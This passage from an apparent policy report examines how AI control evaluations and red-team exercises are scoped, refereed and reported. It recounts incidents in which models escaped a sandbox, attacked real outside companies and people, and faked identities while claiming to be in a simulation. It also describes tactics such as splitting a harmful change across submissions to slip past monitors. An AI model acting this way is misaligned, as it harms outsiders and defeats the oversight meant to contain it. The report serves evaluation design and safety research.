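Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. In one check, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident.

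The researchers then edited the records of the first three incidents and reran the models from chosen points. Mythos 5 became much more likely to write that its target might be real when given stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one decision point, the rate rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those reruns.

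Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Showing the model a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, and it still acted against the company's site in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless browsing. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a proper statement of scope might have prevented the incident.

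However, limits stated only at the start may lose their effect during a long run. In reruns of a Mythos 5 test, the model stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions. The reruns began after the model had already started to misbehave, so a rule given at the outset might work better than these results suggest, but an evaluator would be unwise to rely on it alone.

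The result for the internal research model was more encouraging. Researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where it found its target gone. Human testers have stop conditions and a number to call. The nearest equivalent for an agent seems to be a working way to stop, which the early Opus 4.6 needed.

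Anthropic also built simulated challenges whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time.

Those last figures are very different from UK AISI's, which were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. UK AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic also counted other acts, such as faking an identity. Anthropic's tasks were also impossible to solve within the rules, and the AI running its simulations actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. Both teams found Mythos 5 far worse than its successors, so that comparison is much more reliable than any single percentage.

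### OpenAI's incident and the changes that followed

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and halted its cyber evaluations. The same thing could have happened to an evaluator who followed the obvious advice to cut off the internet, which is a good reason to have more than one barrier.

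All three organisations then restricted their tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and had resumed most of its work by 1 October. It had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring of evaluations, and reviewed how it designs them. A team that wants open access now has to justify it. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to isolated test environments and to monitoring every use of its Astra model as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

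The most detailed rules are those that Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow when they use unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets them out:

- Run tests in a sandbox without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
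- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

These limits are rules of engagement, except that software enforces several of them. Anthropic also advises testers to word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, whereas a model that discovers the statement is false may start to doubt whether the internet it has found is real.

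### What the extra freedom did to the evidence

UK AISI designed its July evaluation to measure what models could do on two simulated networks, but the test also produced evidence of how they would treat people outside it. An experiment designed to study that propensity would have had clear limits, a task that the model could solve honestly, and some way of telling what the model believed was real. In this evaluation, no instruction specifically ruled out deceiving people or using the internet in an attack, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. UK AISI's investigators could not determine when the model understood that its actions were real.

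Clear rules that protect outsiders also make a violation much easier to interpret. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model is reckless, or careful but misled by the exercise, and initially consider the two equally likely. The rates below are invented. If the limits are unclear and the task seems impossible, a reckless model might attack an outsider in 25% of runs and a careful one in 20%, so an attack raises the chance that the model is reckless only to 56%. If the prompt clearly forbids contact with outsiders and the task has a solution, the reckless model might still attack in 20% of runs but the careful one in only 1%, so an attack raises that chance to 95%.

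The original measurement also became less informative, because an agent that spends hours on an outsider has less time for the simulated network. Its failure to solve the challenge is therefore weaker evidence that the network is hard. Success with an outsider's help would not have measured the network's difficulty either.

Recovering some of the lost meaning took months of further work, and the follow-up had its own problems. Järviniemi and colleagues found two kinds of suspicion that push results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being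 tested, so their low attack rates might reflect better values or better detection of tests.

The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because the belief may explain an attack but would not protect the person attacked. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person, and OpenAI has found models expressing the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use.

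A control evaluation avoids part of this difficulty because the model is told to attack, but those instructions also make the test more dangerous to outsiders. Naming only one target in the instructions is not enough reason to put an agent on an open network when it has been told to be hostile and its filters are off.

### Substitutes for harmful actions

Evaluators can reduce the danger by changing the target, the action, or when someone can intervene. The table compares four ways to do this.

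| Substitute | Main loss of realism | Chance that the model notices |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated targets | Weaknesses that exist only in the live system | High in long or complex tests |
| Recording an action without carrying it out | Everything that would have happened next | Low until the model checks the result |
| Human approval of risky actions | Speed, and some attacks that depend on it | Moderate, because of delays and refusals |
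| Live monitoring that ends the run | The rest of any attack that it stops | Low before the run ends |

Simulated targets protect outsiders best, provided nothing escapes the sandbox. The insurance company already uses a copy of its systems with invented customer data. The copy will miss some faults, such as an unrecorded change to a setting on the live server. The company could look for these by comparing the settings of the two systems, without attacking anyone. If a particular fault has to be tested on the live server, a human team could do it under ordinary rules of engagement.

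The outside world is harder to simulate than an office network. An agent that expects to find millions of websites, programmers and companies may notice that most of them are missing. Even so, in the UK AISI simulations, every model except GPT-6 Astra called internet services real more often than it called them simulated. In a control evaluation, a model that recognises the simulation might attack carelessly because nothing seems to be at stake, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also exploit a quirk of the simulation that the real system lacks, and the safeguards would then look too weak.

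Recording an action without carrying it out suits the insurance company's test particularly well. The bad outcome is the release of a harmful change, and the monitor and the engineers both act before release. The company can let the red team trigger the release, then log the change and discard it. The test loses little realism because the change has already gone through every safeguard under test. If the company also relied on an alarm that detects customer data leaving its network, discarding the change would leave that alarm untested. A test should therefore intercept actions only after the last safeguard it is meant to cover.

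Intercepting an action and scoring it as a success works less well when the attack needs someone to respond. If UK AISI had done this with the proposed change to the open-source project, it would have overstated the danger, since the real maintainer refused the change. The referee could ask a programmer who knows nothing about the attack to play the maintainer. An AI can play the part more cheaply, but Anthropic warns that messages written by a model can reveal that the scenario is simulated.

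Human approval lets a test use the real system, so it is attractive when a copy would be useless. But at one minute per decision, a person would need more than 31 hours to approve every action in a run as long as Mythos 5's. Approving only the actions that could reach outsiders would be much quicker, but somebody has to identify them correctly in advance. Approvers can also miss dangerous actions. If an approver catches 95% of them and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming independent errors.

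Approval can also distort the score. An approver who refuses a harmful step in effect adds a safeguard that the company will not have in ordinary use. The referee should record whether the step would otherwise have gone ahead, and perhaps continue the attack from that point on a copy of the system, much as testers of European banks use leg-ups.

Live monitoring interferes least with a run that stays within its limits. Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the records of its incidents and found that they reliably caught the behaviour. Ordinary safeguards against misuse would also have blocked the three main incidents, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which asked for an attack, as any security exercise does. Such safeguards would prevent the test itself, so the monitor needs to be given the scope of the exercise. It should also judge actions independently of what the model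 says about them, because Anthropic found that a model's claim to be in a simulation could mislead a monitor that considered it.

Evaluators should not count a run that the monitor ends as a failed attack, because the run is unfinished. If the insurance company ran 50 attempts, the protective monitor ended eight and the other 42 failed, the true success rate could be anything from 0% to 16%. Reporting both figures would be more honest than choosing one. If the monitor ends many runs, the task probably pushes the red team towards actions that could affect people outside the test, and the company should redesign it before testing again.

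A sealed copy of the live system is a sensible place to run most control evaluations. The copy can record the final harmful action and discard it, and a monitor can end any run that tries to connect to an outside system. Only the few tests that need a live system would then require human approval. The red team can still have the monitor's instructions, a large token budget and the freedom to choose how it attacks the company's safeguards, because none of these requires access to computers that belong to people outside the test.

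## Who sets the rules and what the report must disclose

Someone has to decide which accounts the red team gets, when an attempt ends and whether a doubtful success counts. At the insurance company, the obvious choice is the manager who commissioned the monitor, who knows it well but would prefer it to pass. Armed forces have faced this problem for longer than AI companies, and some have published advice on it.

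### What the red-teaming handbooks recommend

The most useful advice on simulated attacks is in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board used "red team" broadly, to include teams that play an adversary, devil's advocates, and advisers who give leaders an independent judgment. It thought the Pentagon's record with red teams was mixed at best.

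The board listed several ways that red teams fail. A team can lose its independence, sometimes by trying to work out what the sponsor wants. It can be so far removed from the decision that nobody listens, or lose its leaders' trust by leaking information. Board members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A team that plays an adversary may also assume the adversary thinks as the team does, or have too few resources to challenge the defenders.

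The board recommended "independence with accountability". A red team should be independent of the programme it attacks, but someone should hold it accountable for being relevant, punctual and discreet. It also needs senior leaders who will protect it and seriously consider its findings, though they don't have to accept them.

One of the board's successful examples was a Navy team that had been looking since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might find and threaten American missile submarines. The team had detailed access to the submarine programme and answered to a senior official outside it who could order fixes. The board called this access vital for the Navy team but said that in general "the level of access can be a control variable", which an organiser can set differently for different tests.

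The US missile defence programme had tried giving its red teams different levels of access. Some teams worked out what an enemy might build and had little contact with the defenders. Others looked for weaknesses in the American system, which required a constant exchange of detailed information that proved hard to keep up. A third kind was about half a dozen young officers and officials with recent engineering degrees and no classified information. They built countermeasures from commercial electronics and standard machine tools, several of which reached flight tests. The board could not tell whether this work had much effect on the programme.

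The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*, which reached its third edition in 2021, and the US Army's *Red Team Handbook* mostly cover a different activity, criticising analysis and plans. In typical exercises, people list the assumptions a plan depends on, or imagine that it has already failed and explain why. An earlier British edition defined red teaming as the independent use of such techniques to help an "end user" make a better decision. The American handbook particularly emphasises rank. In one exercise, people write ideas on unsigned cards, then swap and score them, so a junior officer's objection is scored before anyone knows who wrote it.

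Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) covers both critique and simulated attack. His first rule is that the boss must support the work. Others include placing the team outside the hierarchy but close enough to understand the organisation, being willing to act on bad news, and not red-teaming so often that everyone is exhausted.

The advice on senior backing and separation carries over easily to control evaluations, but the advice on cooperation needs more care. The board wanted the red and blue teams to interact often and wrote that red teaming is not a "win or lose game". This makes sense when the red team is criticising a plan, but if the teams talk halfway through a simulated attack, the red team could reveal what the blue team should look for. The blue team should explain the system before the exercise starts, and both teams can review the results afterwards.

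Limits also do more harm in a simulated attack than in a devil's advocate's critique. If a devil's advocate may not discuss the budget, readers of the critique can see that the budget is missing. But readers can't tell from an attacker's success rate what restrictions the attacker was under.

### Developers that test their own safeguards

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said the standard practice in AI is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select.

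Outsiders can evaluate a model without the developer's involvement only if they can already use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But nobody can test the safeguards inside a company without its consent, and companies have kept a lot of discretion over when to give it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company works with outsiders to stress-test its safeguards if it deems this warranted and good testing is available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

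The US nuclear industry had a more obvious conflict of interest. In 2004 its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security firm Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for the force-on-force drills. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards. If the attackers won, the firm might lose a contract to guard the plant. A Wackenhut subsidiary also employed the guards at Y-12, where the inspector general had just called a drill's results tainted.

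The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that its own staff oversaw and judged the drills, that the attackers had a separate chain of command, and that none of them could attack the plant where they normally worked. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results. The critics relied more on the incentive than on proof that any attacker had gone easy on a colleague. The NRC's measures would have made open collusion difficult, but they would have done less to stop an attacker from not trying very hard.

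A conflict of this kind makes a red team's losses much weaker evidence but barely affects its wins. The well-matched red team from earlier beats weak safeguards 90% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that it holds back, and holding back cuts its win rate to 5% against either, then a loss is less reassuring. Starting from even odds, a loss now leaves a 23% chance that the safeguards are weak, compared with 10% if the red team never holds back. A win still raises the chance to 89%, almost the same as before. A developer's report that its own red team broke its safeguards is therefore almost as credible as it would be without the conflict, and outside checks are most useful when the red team reports that it failed.

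Insiders' knowledge of the system is a reason to include them in the test, but not to let them control the rules. The usual argument for insider control is that insiders know the system best, as an NRC official said in defence of letting plants run their own drills. This is largely true, and an outsider might need weeks to learn which of the insurance company's servers matter. But the Navy's submarine team had the programme's details without answering to it. The insurance company's engineers could similarly brief the red team while somebody else decides what is allowed and what counts as a success.

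### Fixed rules, separate referees and outside evaluators

The easiest remedy is to write down the rules, the assumed adversary and the definition of success before the test starts, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. This prevents a manager from quietly redefining success once the red team starts winning. But rules fixed in advance may still be bad, and no set of rules covers every situation, so someone will still have to make rulings during the test.

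A separate referee can make those rulings. The referee should not report to the owner of the safeguards and should be free to keep an embarrassing successful attack in the results. The insurance company could use its internal audit department, which already reports on other managers' work. This costs little, but the auditors may need technical help to judge whether an attack was realistic, and they still work for a company that would like good results.

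Outside evaluators are further from the company's interests, but they may depend on it in other ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper studies twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had the expertise to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the tools.

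In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design of tests were never more than partially independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The distinction between designing tests and running them is still useful for control evaluations. A red team might choose every attack itself while the developer decides how many tokens it gets, which program scores the results and whether the test continues after a week of poor results.

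*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights beforehand, because a developer might otherwise restrict access partway through or block an evaluator from following up a worrying finding. It also warns that evaluators could lose independence if the developer has too much control over their notes and records. Rotating evaluators can reduce the risk that they grow too close to the developer, but each new team has to learn the system.

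Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it assesses. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle both funding and accreditation.

A common fund would remove one source of pressure, but probably not the main one. METR already accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and tokens. An evaluator in that position could worry that it would lose access to the next model if it wrote a harsh report. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of current independence rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, using an invented evaluator who fears not being invited back unless the report is glowing. An agreement covering several future models, which the company could end only for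 stated reasons such as a security breach, would address this worry more directly than changing who pays.

For a low-stakes assistant, fixed rules and an internal referee are probably enough. A company should also pay for an outside red team if it plans to rely on a null result for a decision that could harm many people outside the company.

### What the EU Code of Practice and AEF-1 require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Their testers should be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and should give the model tools like those it will have when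 deployed.

This standard is sensible for misuse but fits control evaluations less well. A control evaluation tests safeguards against a hostile model rather than a person misusing one, so the Code gives little guidance on how capable a control red team should be. What counts as "state-of-the-art" also changes every few months, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a particular test met the standard.

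The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a developer may go without them if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if developers define "qualified" very strictly. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office has since held on the subject.

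Under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. "Appropriate" may refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these three readings to their three access levels. If they are right, one developer could offer black-box access and another white-box access, and both could call it appropriate.

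The Code is more exact about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released about two months after the Code. Even 20 business days is only four weeks, a third of the 12 weeks that European banks' red teams get. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model, so that the evaluators finish testing a version nobody will use.

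Regulators may get more access than outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change, draft rules from early 2026 would let the European Commission demand a model's weights, inspect the systems that run it and have every level of access that the developer's employees have. Employee-level access would be particularly useful for a control evaluation, because an AI assistant working inside the company may have much the same access.

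AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions for an independent evaluation:

- Technical access: at least open-ended querying, and ideally access to the model's internals.
- Computing: enough for evaluators to explore and to repeat tests.
- Time: enough for a thorough assessment.
- Autonomy: the evaluators control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

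The last condition matters most for a red team, because a developer that controls the scope can exclude the attack most likely to work. The other conditions rely on imprecise words such as "enough", and Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains when each type of access is necessary. AEF-1 also assumes that the developer has already given the evaluator access. Even so, the standard is not easy to meet. None of the eight African evaluations that Adan and colleagues could compare with it documented every condition, and they think few academic evaluations anywhere would.

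Bak-Coleman's main complaint is about conflicts of interest. He says AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also objects that AEF-1 lets a developer's competitor own and control an evaluator, provided the evaluator discloses the ownership. This last gap could bias a test in the opposite direction, towards making safeguards look weak.

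The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is stricter on some of these points. It calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. By then, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

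The Code and AEF-1 were written for AI evaluations in general, not for a contest between a red team and a blue team. An evaluator could comply with either and still leave readers unsure which rulings decided the result.

### A restriction record for an invented evaluation

The Defense Science Board understood that the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 would document when and why they constrained the opposing force, but the most detailed public account of the constraints is the memo in which Van Riper rated each one. The board concluded that the event had been more a demonstration than an experiment.

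*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a reporting template for AI evaluations that covers conflicts of interest, pay, level of access, computing, time and money. These mostly describe conditions at the start of an evaluation. The report on a control evaluation also needs to list each ruling made while the evaluation was running and its likely effect on the result.

Suppose the insurance company runs a new test lasting 20 business days, with its head of internal audit as referee. The assumed adversary is an assistant with ordinary permissions that has read every file it can open. The red team makes 40 attempts to release a harmful change, 20 in each half of the test, and three succeed. In the table, "favoured" is relative to the position the assumed adversary would really be in.

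| Forbidden or granted | Reason | Favoured | Possible effect | Conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted: the monitor's instructions | They are in the code store that the assistant uses | Neither | Large | An attacker without them would do as well |
| Withheld: the daily draw of changes for engineers to check | The assistant cannot reach the system that runs it | Neither | Large | The safeguards would hold if the draw leaked |
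| Forbidden: more than 5 million tokens per attempt | The company enforces the same limit in ordinary use | Neither | Moderate | The safeguards would hold under a higher limit |
| Forbidden: attacks on live systems | To protect customers and outsiders | Unclear | Small to moderate | The live servers have no faults of their own |
| Granted: engineers knew the dates of the test | Managers needed to arrange cover | Defence | Large | Engineers would be as alert in an ordinary month |
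| Forbidden from day 11: splitting one harmful change across several submissions | The extra reviews were delaying real work | Defence | Very large | Three successes in 40 is a fair measure of the safeguards |
| Leg-up on day 16: ten changes that the monitor had blocked went to the engineers as though it had passed them | No attempt was reaching the engineers | Attack | Large | The engineers' miss rate is the chance of a harmful release |

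Without the record, the company would probably report a success rate of 7.5%, which is misleading because the rules changed. All three successes came in the first half, from the red team's eight attempts at splitting. In the second half, when splitting was forbidden, all 20 attempts failed. If the true success rate had stayed at the first half's 15%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been only 4%.

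The company should worry most about the three successes in eight split attempts, or 38%. The real assistant can split its changes, and would presumably keep doing so if it found that this worked. Even if the attempts were independent, eight are too few for a precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. The company could get a more precise estimate fairly easily by running 20 more split attempts in a week when the extra reviews would not delay anything.

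The engineers caught nine of the ten changes in the leg-up. The referee should exclude these ten from the 40 attempts and report them as a separate test of the engineers.

The record should also name whoever asked for each ruling. If the monitor's manager requested the change on day 11, readers have a reason to examine it more closely, even though the delays were real. The referee should write each entry when making the ruling, before anyone knows how the test will end. The red team and the blue team can each add a rating of the ruling's effect. Both teams have an interest in how that effect is rated, so where they disagree, the report should give both ratings.

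Publishing all of this could help an attacker. In its account of a discussion among national AI institutes, UK AISI reports that it is still an open question what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. According to a UK AISI summary, Canada's institute has since argued for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards.

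The restriction record suits that approach because most of what readers need to know is not sensitive. The insurance company can disclose that the red team had the monitor's instructions without printing them. The entry for day 11 is harder to publish because it reveals an attack that works. Until the company fixes the weakness, the public version could say only that the referee banned the red team's one successful method halfway through the test. A confidential version for the board and the regulator could describe the method.
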